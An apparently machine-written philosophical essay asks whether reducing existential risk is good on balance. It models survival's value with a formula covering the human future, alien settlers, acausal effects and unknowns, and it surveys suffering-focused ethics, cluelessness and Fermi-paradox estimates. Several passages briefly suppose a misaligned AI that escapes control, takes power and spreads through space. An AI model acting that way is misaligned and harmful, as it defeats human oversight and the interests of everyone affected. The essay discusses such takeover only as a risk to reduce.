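# Is reducing existential risk robustly good? Aliens, acausal reasoning and unknown factors

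## Setting up the comparison

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential. Commonly cited sources are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Many people who work to reduce these risks do so for the sake of everyone who might live over the coming millions or billions of years. The question here is whether their work makes the world better or worse overall, judged impartially, so that welfare counts equally no matter who has it or where and when it occurs.

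Whether humanity's survival is good depends on how everything that would follow from it compares with everything that would follow from a catastrophe. The answer may seem obvious, and perhaps survival is good, but people usually don't examine what would follow from a catastrophe.

### The standard case

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its classic form in 1984. As Thorstad restates it in *High risk, low reward*, Parfit asks readers to imagine a war that kills ninety-nine per cent of humanity. Billions die, nations fall, and recovery takes centuries. He then asks them to imagine that the same war kills everyone. Parfit held that the second war would be many times worse than the first, because it would also prevent every generation that might have descended from the remaining one per cent.

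Nick Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who add up welfare and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, quotes both statements and argues against the rule.

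Thorstad uses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk q of catastrophe, and nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q, which is four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by f × q. Survival is worth v/q, so the action is worth (f × q) × (v/q) = fv, regardless of the initial risk.

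Thorstad uses this to argue that pessimistic estimates of the risk don't raise the value of reducing it, and that this value may be far from astronomical unless risk soon falls to a very low level. The argument is about how large the value is. In the model, the value can't be negative as long as v is positive, because the model assigns zero value to everything after a catastrophe.

So the standard case has two premises that its defenders rarely argue for at length. One is that v is positive, meaning that a future shaped by humans contains more good than bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that writers on extinction often assume this, and finds that if we are ignorant enough about whether it is true, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

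The other premise, that extinction has a value of zero, assumes that if humans do not fill the universe with something of value, nobody will. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) quotes a 2023 exchange in which the philosopher William MacAskill questioned this assumption. He suggested that one could reasonably put a 90% probability on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and 90% on aliens settling the solar systems we would have settled, and expect such civilisations to be about as valuable as ours. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who uses the available resources and how. Ord replied that he had not treated aliens explicitly, partly because he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

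### What each catastrophe leaves behind

The term "existential catastrophe" covers events with very different aftermaths. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simplest definition, which equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction must come early to count as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe also doesn't require extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) that takes power and creates a future of almost no value but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

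The first case is a pandemic that kills every human but leaves the rest of nature intact. The star systems and galaxies our descendants would have settled may then stay empty forever, or another space-faring civilisation may reach them, perhaps billions of years later. The region at stake is the reachable universe, the part that something leaving Earth could still reach despite cosmic expansion.

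The replacement could also come from Earth. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz noted in a 2018 essay on extinction that Earth has hundreds of millions of habitable years left, and another intelligent species might evolve in that time and go to space in our place. MacAskill suggested that a reasonable person could put both probabilities at 90%. If they are independent, and the new species on Earth would settle space, the chance that our region stays empty is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Others would put both probabilities much lower.

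Takeover by a misaligned AI differs from a pandemic if the AI spreads into space, because it then occupies the region that aliens could have settled after human extinction. The main comparison then depends on what the AI does with the resources there, rather than on the aliens' values. Some AI disasters would still leave the region open, since an AI could destroy civilisation and then break down, or have no use for other stars. Riché suggests research on giving early AI systems a preference against colonising space, so that if they escaped control they would leave the region to someone else.

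In other catastrophes, such as a global dictatorship that never ends, humans stay in charge. The comparison is then between two human futures, one much worse than the other, and aliens matter less.

### A formula for the difference

The bookkeeping is simple enough to put in one line. For each unit of resources that our descendants would settle, survival instead of extinction is worth

**D = h − r·a + E + X**

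A unit of resources can be any fixed amount of matter and energy, for example one average star system. The letters stand for the following:

- **h** is the average value per unit that a human-shaped future would produce. It is negative if that future contains more suffering than well-being.
- **r** is the share of our would-be territory that others would eventually settle if we did not. It runs from 0 to 1 and includes any successor species from Earth. How large it is depends on models of how common civilisations are, which come later.
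- **a** is the average value per unit that those others would produce.
- **E** is the effect of our survival on other civilisations and through them. Our descendants might fight them or trade with them, or rescue beings who suffer under them. E also includes acausal considerations: reasons that rest on a correlation between our choices and those of agents we cannot affect.
- **X** stands for everything relevant that nobody has thought of.

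The first two terms come from subtracting the value produced after extinction from the value produced if we survive. If our descendants would settle N units, survival yields N × h. After extinction, others settle r × N of those units and produce r × N × a, while the rest stay empty and count for zero. The difference, divided by N, is h − r·a.

Some invented numbers illustrate the formula. Suppose E and X are zero and h is 1. In an otherwise empty universe, r is 0 and D is 1, which is the standard case. If others would settle 80% of the territory (r = 0.8) and do equally well with it (a = 1), D falls to 0.2. If they would do 1.5 times as well (a = 1.5), D is −0.2, and survival makes the universe worse even though the human future is good. If they would produce misery (a = −1), D rises to 1.8, because our descendants' presence prevents that misery.

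The human future can also be worth saving even if it is bad. If h is −1, a is −2 and r is still 0.8, D is 0.6, because a bad civilisation has displaced a worse one. So neither premise of the standard case is necessary for its conclusion. Leaving E and X aside, the conclusion holds when h is greater than r·a.

Riché combines two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other civilisations would claim most of the resources whether or not humanity does, so r is close to 1. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a human civilisation would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others, so a is close to h. If both hold, h and r·a nearly cancel, and changing the chance that humanity goes to space achieves little compared with improving what it does there. Riché calls the combination the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis and concludes from it that longtermists, who give the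 far future decisive weight, should care much less about nuclear and biological risks than they do now. This near-cancellation also means that the sign of D depends on E and X, the two terms people know least about.

If a misaligned AI takes over and spreads through space, **m**, the average value per unit it would produce, replaces r·a, so we compare h with m. E and X still apply, but with separate values, because aliens would meet the AI instead of our descendants. If the AI spreads only with probability s, and otherwise leaves the region free, the main terms become h − s·m − (1 − s)·r·a. Suppose the AI is certain to spread (s = 1), what it produces has no value (m = 0), h and a are both 1, and r is 0.8. Preventing the takeover is then worth 1 per unit, while preventing extinction by pandemic is worth only 0.2.

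D measures the value of survival, but actual policies do more than change the odds of survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If h is 1 and the universe is empty, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.05, so the government would do more harm than good. If a crowded universe lowers D to 0.2, the gain shrinks to 0.002 but the loss is still 0.05. This strengthens the case for prioritising the future's quality over its mere existence.

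The formula makes two simplifications. First, it adds value up unit by unit. This suits an impartial standpoint that counts all welfare, but it fails on views that set a ceiling on total value, where the worth of one more settled galaxy depends on how much good already exists. Second, it treats r and a as separate, but they may be linked, in which case multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. For example, there might be even odds between a crowded universe of decent civilisations (r = 1, a = 1) and an empty one in which the rare civilisation would be cruel (r = 0, a = −1). The averages of r and a are 0.5 and 0, which multiply to 0, but the true expected value of r·a is 0.5.

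### The factors that fill in the terms

Jim Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, drew up a list of fifteen potentially crucial factors that anyone must consider before calling the reduction of existential risk good for the long-run future. He gave them as a plain list. They sort under the terms of the formula like this:

| Part of the comparison | Buhler's factors |
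|---|---|
| What counts as value, in every term | What is valuable or disvaluable, and which goods make up for which evils; which animals are moral subjects, and to what extent |
| Value of a human-shaped future (h) | Whether and when humanity stops farming animals with miserable lives; whether it spreads wildlife to other celestial bodies; how well wild animals fare; whether digital minds can be sentient, and how their development goes; how many parties develop transformative AI, and what they value; how likely conflict or malevolent actors are to cause astronomical suffering |
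| How much territory is at stake | Whether humanity colonises space, how far, and which actors do it |
| Share settled by others (r) | The probability that another civilisation takes over if humanity goes extinct or loses power, and when |
| Effects on and through others (E) | The overall impact of conflict between civilisations; the gains from peaceful trade |
| Unknown factors (X) | What to make of unknown unknowns |
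| The total | How all these factors interact; how to weigh them against one another |

Most of the list concerns h, and little of it concerns a. It includes whether another civilisation would replace ours but not how good that civilisation would be. Buhler discusses that question right after the list and finds systematic reasons on both sides. The list also omits acausal reasoning, which appears only in his replies to readers.

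Buhler gives the list to show that nobody can reach a verdict from it without judgement calls, by which he means intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Two equally able people with the same evidence could weigh the fifteen factors and disagree about whether reducing existential risk is good or bad, without either having made a mistake.

One reader objected that survival at least keeps options open, since living people can still correct errors. Buhler answers that this argument depends on three assumptions: future people would be more confident than we are about whether their survival is good, they would be right, and the benefit in the cases where survival turns out good would exceed the harm in the cases where it turns out bad, even allowing for their power to undo our mistake. It seems fair to require all three. The option-value argument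 fits within the formula as a reason to expect h to be high, and its strength depends on the evidence about how our descendants would decide.

### Credence, expected value and robustness

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In an easy case from Elga (2010), *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, thousands of tosses of a biased coin have come up heads 83% of the time, without any pattern, so your credence in heads on the next toss should be 0.83. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, adds that credences in this sense are judgements of how plausible something is, which then guide decisions, and need not match the odds at which a person would agree to bet.

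The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue that has a 0.2 chance of saving fifty people and otherwise saves nobody has an expected value of ten lives. Similarly, if we have a credence of 0.6 that D is 1 and a credence of 0.4 that D is −1, the expected value of D is 0.2.

Two theories differ on which probabilities belong in that sum. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, contrasts them by what can count as a motive. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the results that an action might produce can count. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a strong correlation between the action and something desirable can also count, even if the action does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between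 two isolated players who think alike. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. If your choice matches your partner's nine times in ten, EDT values cooperating at 2.7 and defecting at 1.3, so it recommends cooperating. CDT recommends defecting, because your choice has no influence on your partner's and defecting gets you 1 more whatever your partner does. For D, the choice between these theories decides whether the acausal part of E counts at all.

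Credences are harder to assign when the evidence is thin. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis imagine a game with an unfamiliar, oddly shaped object whose sides are marked A and B. On the standard Bayesian account, you should have a precise credence that it will land on A, a single number such as 0.5. The alternative is an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions that might put the chance of A anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one opinion and together represent what you believe. Elga argues that perfectly rational agents never need imprecise credences. DiGiovanni thinks that people often do, but that dispute has to wait until the terms of D are filled in.

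An imprecise credence can leave a question indeterminate, which is easy to confuse with a credence of 50%. The two respond differently to a small piece of new evidence. If you think D is exactly zero in expectation, a consideration worth 0.1 in favour of survival should make you favour survival. If your committee's estimates of D run from −1 to 2, the same consideration shifts the range to −0.9 to 2.1, and the members still disagree about the sign.

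The last distinction is between an action that is positive on someone's best guess and one that is robustly good. Suppose three members of a committee all set h to 1 and ignore E and X. The first thinks others would settle 30% of our territory and do half as well with it as we would, so D is 0.85. The second sets r to 0.9 and a to 1, so D is 0.1. The third also sets r to 0.9 but thinks the others would do somewhat better than us, with a at 1.3, so D is −0.17. The average D is 0.26, so the best guess favours survival. But survival is not robustly good for this committee, because that would require every member's D to be positive. DiGiovanni states the corresponding rule for choices, called maximality, by which we should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set.

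An action can be robustly good in this sense and still turn out badly. Wearing a seat belt is robustly good for a driver, although a belt occasionally traps someone, because every sensible estimate of the odds favours wearing it. Much depends on which estimates count as sensible, since no action would ever pass if every conceivable estimate counted, and any best guess would pass if only one did. Someone who could rule out, on the evidence, both a bad human future and any other settlers would be back to the standard case, apart from E and X.

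## Estimating the value of a human-shaped future

To rule out a bad human future, we would need a good estimate of h, the average value per unit of resources that our descendants would produce. People who have tried to estimate h disagree even about whether it is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made one of the fullest attempts in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume that only the welfare of sentient beings matters, that welfare adds up across beings, and that creating a happy being is good and creating a miserable one is bad. Under these assumptions, the estimate depends nearly entirely on futures in which our descendants settle space, because those futures contain almost all the expected beings.

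### Extending the present into space

One way to estimate h is to imagine today's civilisation on many more planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the value for the humans in it is probably positive. In surveys, most people say they are happy and report more good feelings than bad ones day to day. But people may call a life worth living for reasons other than how it feels, and the agony of the worst-off might outweigh the contentment of the majority.

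Animals make the estimate much harder. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Animals on factory farms probably have lives worse than no life. Most small wild animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early and often painfully. The ratio of animals to humans will probably fall, since animal farming may end and space settlers may take little wildlife with them. Even so, a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants spread wildlife to a million Earth-sized planets would add, in expectation, as much wild-animal life as Earth contains.

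The weight given to each insect matters as much as the number of insects. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, h is positive if each being's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, and negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a human has 100 billion neurons, an insect has 100,000, and a future contains 100,000 insects per human. Before weighting, each human has a welfare of +1 and each insect −1. Under the first rule, an insect counts for a millionth of a human, so the insects contribute −0.1 and the total is +0.9 per human. Under the square-root rule, an insect counts for a thousandth of a human, so the insects contribute −100 and the total is −99 per human.

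Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is. Other guesses in the model can also flip the sign, such as whether humanity will eventually help wild animals. The method also extrapolates from 200 years of industrial history to a future that could last 500 million years on Earth alone. Someone using this method a few centuries ago might not have known that there was a universe to settle, or considered that animals matter. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolation leaves the sign of h unclear, which seems right.

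### What future people will want

In their other approach, Brauner and Grosse-Holz set present conditions aside and consider what future people will want. Anyone able to settle other stars will have far more power than we do to shape the world as they like, so their preferences will matter a great deal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these preferences with the ones we would hold after ideal reflection, with much more time and knowledge. The two sets are parallel if future people want what we would want, anti-parallel if they see value exactly where we would see disvalue, and orthogonal if they care about things we would regard as neutral. An AI that fills space with paperclips has orthogonal preferences, because it has no particular aversion to flourishing lives, just as we have none to paperclips.

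If future people reflect on ethics, they will do so with better information than we have, and their preferences should at least partly match the ones we would reach on reflection. If they don't reflect, or their values drift at random, their values are much more likely to be orthogonal (unrelated) to ours than anti-parallel (opposed), because very few of the countless things people could care about are the opposite of what we care about. So on average, their values should lie somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours, and what they do on purpose should be more good than bad.

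This assumes that future people will care about others at all, but natural selection might favour those who want only power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond with the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that selection among agents who plan far ahead would favour patience rather than selfishness, because a patient altruist also gathers and defends resources. They also quote the writer Brian Tomasik, who points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today. He would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

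Selection will also affect what our descendants believe about the value of life. A civilisation that spreads through space will descend from people who wanted to survive, have children and expand, since cultures that discouraged those things tend to disappear. Its members will therefore be inclined to believe that life is worth the suffering in it, whether or not that is true, and further reflection may not change their minds. If suffering in fact matters far more than happiness, a thoughtful and well-meaning civilisation could make a future that is bad overall, even if it understood ethics better than we do.

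This argument shows a possible bias without showing that the belief is false. Defenders of the opposite view can point to a bias too, because people can't picture how much good a galaxy of happy lives would contain and may give it too little weight.

### Suffering as a by-product

Good intentions don't prevent harmful side effects. Hardly anyone who eats meat wants animals to suffer, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that factory farming harms animals more than it benefits people. They worry about "sentient tools", beings that powerful agents create because they are useful. These might be insects released to make a planet habitable, or digital minds that do work or populate simulations. If digital minds can be sentient, such tools could far outnumber their makers, and the tools' welfare would then largely determine how good the future is.

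It is unclear whether sentient tools would have bad lives by default. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because one injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. A designed mind need not have that imbalance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suspect that makers could prevent most suffering in their tools without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for the tools would help a lot.

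They then argue that happiness and suffering created deliberately could matter more than any that arise as by-products. Someone who builds a mind to be happy, rather than to do a job, can devote resources directly to happiness and may get orders of magnitude more welfare from them. Minds built to suffer could likewise produce far more suffering, but they expect far more people to want happy minds. So h could be positive even if our descendants spent most of their resources on things of no moral value. This optimism rests on the belief that the rather good futures contain more value than the rather bad ones contain disvalue, which could be true even if most futures aren't good.

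Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that h is positive on most welfarist views, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative only on views that give suffering fairly strong priority. They are more confident that reducing extinction risk is good, because there they also consider who might replace us and the other benefits of avoiding catastrophes. They give little weight to the chance that wiser descendants would decide against settling space, because nobody wise is in charge in the worst futures.

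The history of farming casts doubt on the claim about slight concern. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming grew enormously even as many people came to care more about animals. People may also find it harder to sympathise with digital minds than with pigs.

People who aren't sadistic could also create minds built to suffer, to use them as threats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention this possibility but expect it to consume few resources, because conflict is bad for everyone and a civilisation that has avoided extinction is probably well coordinated. That is a reasonable guess, but rational parties sometimes fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them.

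A further objection is that good may be harder to produce than bad. Many people who care about the far future think that value is complex, so that a world needs friendship, knowledge, freedom, variety and more to be really good, and loses most of its value if one of these is missing. Suffering seems simpler, since a world of mindless pain is clearly terrible, while a world of mindless pleasure may be only slightly good. If that is right, people who try to create a good world will often fail, while others can do great harm through carelessness alone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument is strongest for those who think that happiness is all there is to value, because happiness is about as easy to produce deliberately as misery.

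A lot therefore depends on how much more effort will go into good than into harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess a ratio of 40 to 1 when estimating whether our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere (part of E in the formula). They suppose a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about, in which case a quarter of altruistic effort would go to reducing existing harm. On these assumptions, for every 100 units of resources spent on helping or harming, 2.5 create new harm and about 5 relieve existing harm, so survival looks good even to someone who cares only about reducing harm. At 10 to 1, the same calculation gives 10 units of new harm and 4.5 of relief, so survival looks bad to that person. New harm and relief are equal at 21 to 1. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their numbers wild guesses, and it is hard to see what evidence could show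 whether the ratio is closer to 40 or 10.

### How the answer changes with the ethics

Two people who agree on every fact about the future can still disagree about the sign of h. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a mildly good future, which contains 3 units of happiness and 1 of suffering for each unit of resources. There is a 30% chance of a future empty of value, and a 10% chance of a very bad one, with 6 units of suffering and no happiness. Let w be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Then

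**h = 0.6 × (3 − w) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6w) = 1.8 − 1.2w**

| Ethical view | What counts | h |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Happiness and suffering equally (w = 1) | +0.6 |
| Slightly suffering-focused | Suffering one and a half times as much (w = 1.5) | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | Suffering twice as much (w = 2) | −0.6 |
| Strongly suffering-focused | Suffering ten times as much (w = 10) | −10.2 |
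| Person-affecting, symmetric | Neither, for beings who would not otherwise exist | 0 |
| Person-affecting, asymmetric | Only the suffering of such beings (with w = 1) | −1.2 |

At w = 2 the mildly good future is still worth having, since 3 − 2 = 1. The average is negative because the very bad future now counts for −12.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz could fairly object that the example leaves out the futures they think matter most, those in which someone deliberately optimises for value. Suppose we move one percentage point from the empty futures to a future with 1,000 units of happiness and, using their ratio of 40 to 1, a fortieth of a point to a future with 1,000 units of suffering. Then h is 11.8 − 1.45w, which stays positive until w reaches about 8. Even someone very optimistic about the facts needs some limit on w, because when w is 40 the optimised futures cancel out and only the ordinary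 ones remain.

Nobody knows how good an optimised future could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* collects evidence about how widely experiences differ in intensity. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. This evidence doesn't settle what a designed mind could feel. The weight w is also hard to estimate, because happiness and suffering have no common unit, and people who disagree about w may partly be disagreeing about how to measure them.

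Some people hold that no finite weight is high enough, because every finite weight leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world of perfect lives is worse than one where vast numbers of beings live in agony, so long as the second world also has enough lives that are barely worth living. Raising w doesn't avoid this, since we can multiply the number of barely good lives by w. They therefore hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On that view, h is negative if there is any real chance of such suffering, however good everything else is.

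The view is also hard to accept because, if extreme suffering always takes precedence, even a tiny added risk of it seems to outweigh any ordinary benefit. A person would then have reason never to walk to the shops. Defenders can correctly reply that every theory in this area implies something hard to accept, which is a good reason not to be certain of any of them.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. Creating a happy person is therefore no improvement, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. On the symmetric version, the lives of future people neither raise nor lower h. Many people find it easier to accept an asymmetric version, on which we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones, so h can't be positive. On either version, a pandemic that killed everyone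 would still be a terrible loss, because it would kill eight billion people who want to live, but that loss isn't part of h and doesn't grow with the number of galaxies.

The expected value of survival can also turn negative on the view that value has an upper limit but no lower limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a happy society of a hundred billion people, which common sense suggests has a good part of all the value a future could have. If that society is near the upper limit, spreading to about 10^22 star systems adds little good. But a civilisation that filled those systems with torment would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the happy society is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of such a future were more than about one in 10^22. The article presents this as a difficulty for theories with an upper limit, and many readers will take it as a reason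 to reject them.

Believing that h is low or negative doesn't settle what to do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote several people with strongly suffering-focused views who disagree with each other. Lukas Gloor considers most work on extinction risk unpromising from such a perspective, and some of it possibly harmful, but makes an exception for AI alignment. Tomasik no longer supports work to reduce risks other than AI. David Pearce argues that only our descendants could end the cruelty of life in the wild, and sees no ethical use in contemplating the destruction of civilisation.

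### If nobody can forecast the sign

*Axiological Cluelessness* considers what follows if we can't forecast the value of the far future at all. The strong form of axiological cluelessness is complete ignorance about whether the world will be good or bad thousands, millions or billions of years from now. The weak form is enough ignorance that our decisions should allow for it. The main evidence is the poor record of forecasting. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts for twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Estimates of the value of survival, by contrast, assume that lives will be good on average for 100 million to 10 billion years. The preprint adds the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it.

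Under the strong form, every good future has an equally plausible bad counterpart. The average value of the far future is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of people alive now. The preprint applies this to a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on healthcare systems around the world, which they expect to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats this century by 1% of its current level. The cost of saving one year of life is

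**C / (N × L × R)**

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of such catastrophes per century, L the life-years lost in one, and R the reduction of 0.01. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L to 10^16 and assume that all those years are good. They use three estimates of the threat, each with a low and a high value. Five of the six resulting costs are at most $50 per life-year, and the sixth is $1,600. The best global health charities, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell, save a life-year for about $100.

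Under strong cluelessness, L falls to 4 × 10^11, which is eight billion people times 50 years each. The preprint reports that the cost then rises to between $32 and about $395,000, and only one of the six estimates still beats the charities. But these figures seem to leave out R, which the original estimates include. With R, the costs are a hundred times higher, from about $3,100 to $39 million, and none of the six beats the charities.

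For the weak form, the preprint assigns probabilities to a hundred futures, ranging from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad. It finds that a 50.1% probability of a future with more good life-years than bad is enough for four of the six estimates to match the charities. If so, the case for reducing extinction risk would hold despite almost any doubt about the sign of h.

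This result appears to contain the same slip. Odds of 50.1 to 49.9 leave at most 0.2% of the original value, so the cost rises at least 500-fold, and an estimate of $31 becomes more than $15,000. For four of the six estimates to stay under $100, the probability of a good future has to be much higher, about 66% if every future is either wholly good or wholly bad and about 81% if futures are spread evenly in between.

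The preprint also calculates how probable a good future must be for the whole future to be worth 10^14 good lives. The required probability is about 50.01% if the future will hold 10^18 lives and 50.00000001% if it will hold 10^24, but close to 100% if it will hold only 10^14. So people who expect an enormous future can value it this highly even if they think a good outcome is only very slightly more likely than not.

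If Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about preferences works at all, it provides such a tilt. A poor record of forecasting trends doesn't show that people are as likely to aim at misery as at happiness, so the strong form's perfect symmetry is hard to accept. But an argument that could easily be mistaken may fail to justify a credence of 50.01% rather than 49.99%. Someone in that position might better describe their credence as indeterminate than as a number close to 50%.

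### Good futures that fall far short

Suppose h is positive. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) argues that survival may still leave most of the achievable value unrealised. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. Forethought illustrates this with a Surviving of 80% and a Flourishing of 10%, where 100% is the best future we could feasibly reach. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

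The figure for Flourishing is low, even though a future without war, poverty or disease sounds close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a great future is a narrow target and that even a society of abundance risks moral catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that different groups may divide space between them. Some might use their share as well as possible while others build endless temples to a favoured god, so whole galaxies could go to uses that are harmless but nearly worthless.

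A future at 10% of the best feasible value could still be wonderful by present standards, so none of this makes h negative. It does mean that anyone who estimates h by imagining the best uses of space will set it far too high, perhaps by a factor of ten. Such a future would also have less good to outweigh any suffering in it, so if suffering is as easy to produce as the objection from complexity implies, a small amount could push h below zero. Forethought takes risks of astronomical suffering seriously but concentrates on making good futures better.

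Forethought also points out that worlds in need of saving are probably worse than average. A world that comes close to destroying itself is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led, which is likely to make its future worse. Suppose our world is equally likely to be careful, with no risk of extinction and an h of 2, or reckless, with a 40% risk and an h of −0.2. Across the futures in which we survive, h averages about 1.2. But work to prevent extinction makes a difference only if our world is reckless, and the human future it saves is then slightly bad.

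## Estimating how much of space others would settle

Even a wonderful human future adds little value if others would otherwise have used the same space just as well. So we next need to estimate r, the share of our descendants' territory that others would eventually settle if we did not. We know of only one planet with life, and we see nobody else. Careful people have derived values of r close to both 0 and 1 from these two facts. They disagree mostly about what we can infer from our own existence about how common life is.

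### The empty sky

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning aliens. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so any civilization that wanted to settle it has had plenty of time. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) calls the apparent lifelessness of the universe the Fermi observation, which is a paradox only if we expected to find other civilizations.

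That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use the equation put in a single best guess for each factor.

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show why this is misleading. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because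 a few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

The real uncertainty is much wider than in the toy example, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and centre it generously on one origin of life per habitable planet. The average number of civilisations in our galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have seen no signs of aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

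The lack of any sign of aliens raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low ends are based on the failure to find signals from nearby stars, which is weak evidence because astronomers have searched so little. The high ends are based on the observation that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy.

We can't infer that r is 15% from an 85% chance that we are alone, because the Drake equation counts only civilisations that exist now, while r also depends on those that will arise over the coming billions of years. The calculation also draws no conclusion from our existence, which turns out to matter more than anything the calculation includes.

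### Hard steps and early humans

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans took about 5 billion years to appear, roughly half the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out what he inferred from this. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence, because the two processes are unrelated. If it usually takes far longer, the star burns out before intelligence evolves on almost every planet, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. Carter preferred this last explanation, which implies that beings like us are rare.

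A hard step is an evolutionary change that was necessary for our existence and on average takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans.

If a single hard step has an average waiting time A, the chance of completing it within a much shorter time T is about T/A. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within T is proportional to T^n. A planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is therefore ten times as likely to complete one hard step, but a million times as likely to complete six.

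The model also implies that on the lucky planets the steps divide the available time into n + 1 roughly equal parts, where n is the number of steps and the last part is the time left over at the end. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this to estimate n. Earth's habitable period lasts about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If the remaining time is one part, n is about 3.9. If the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear is one part, n is 12.5. They use 6 as a middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

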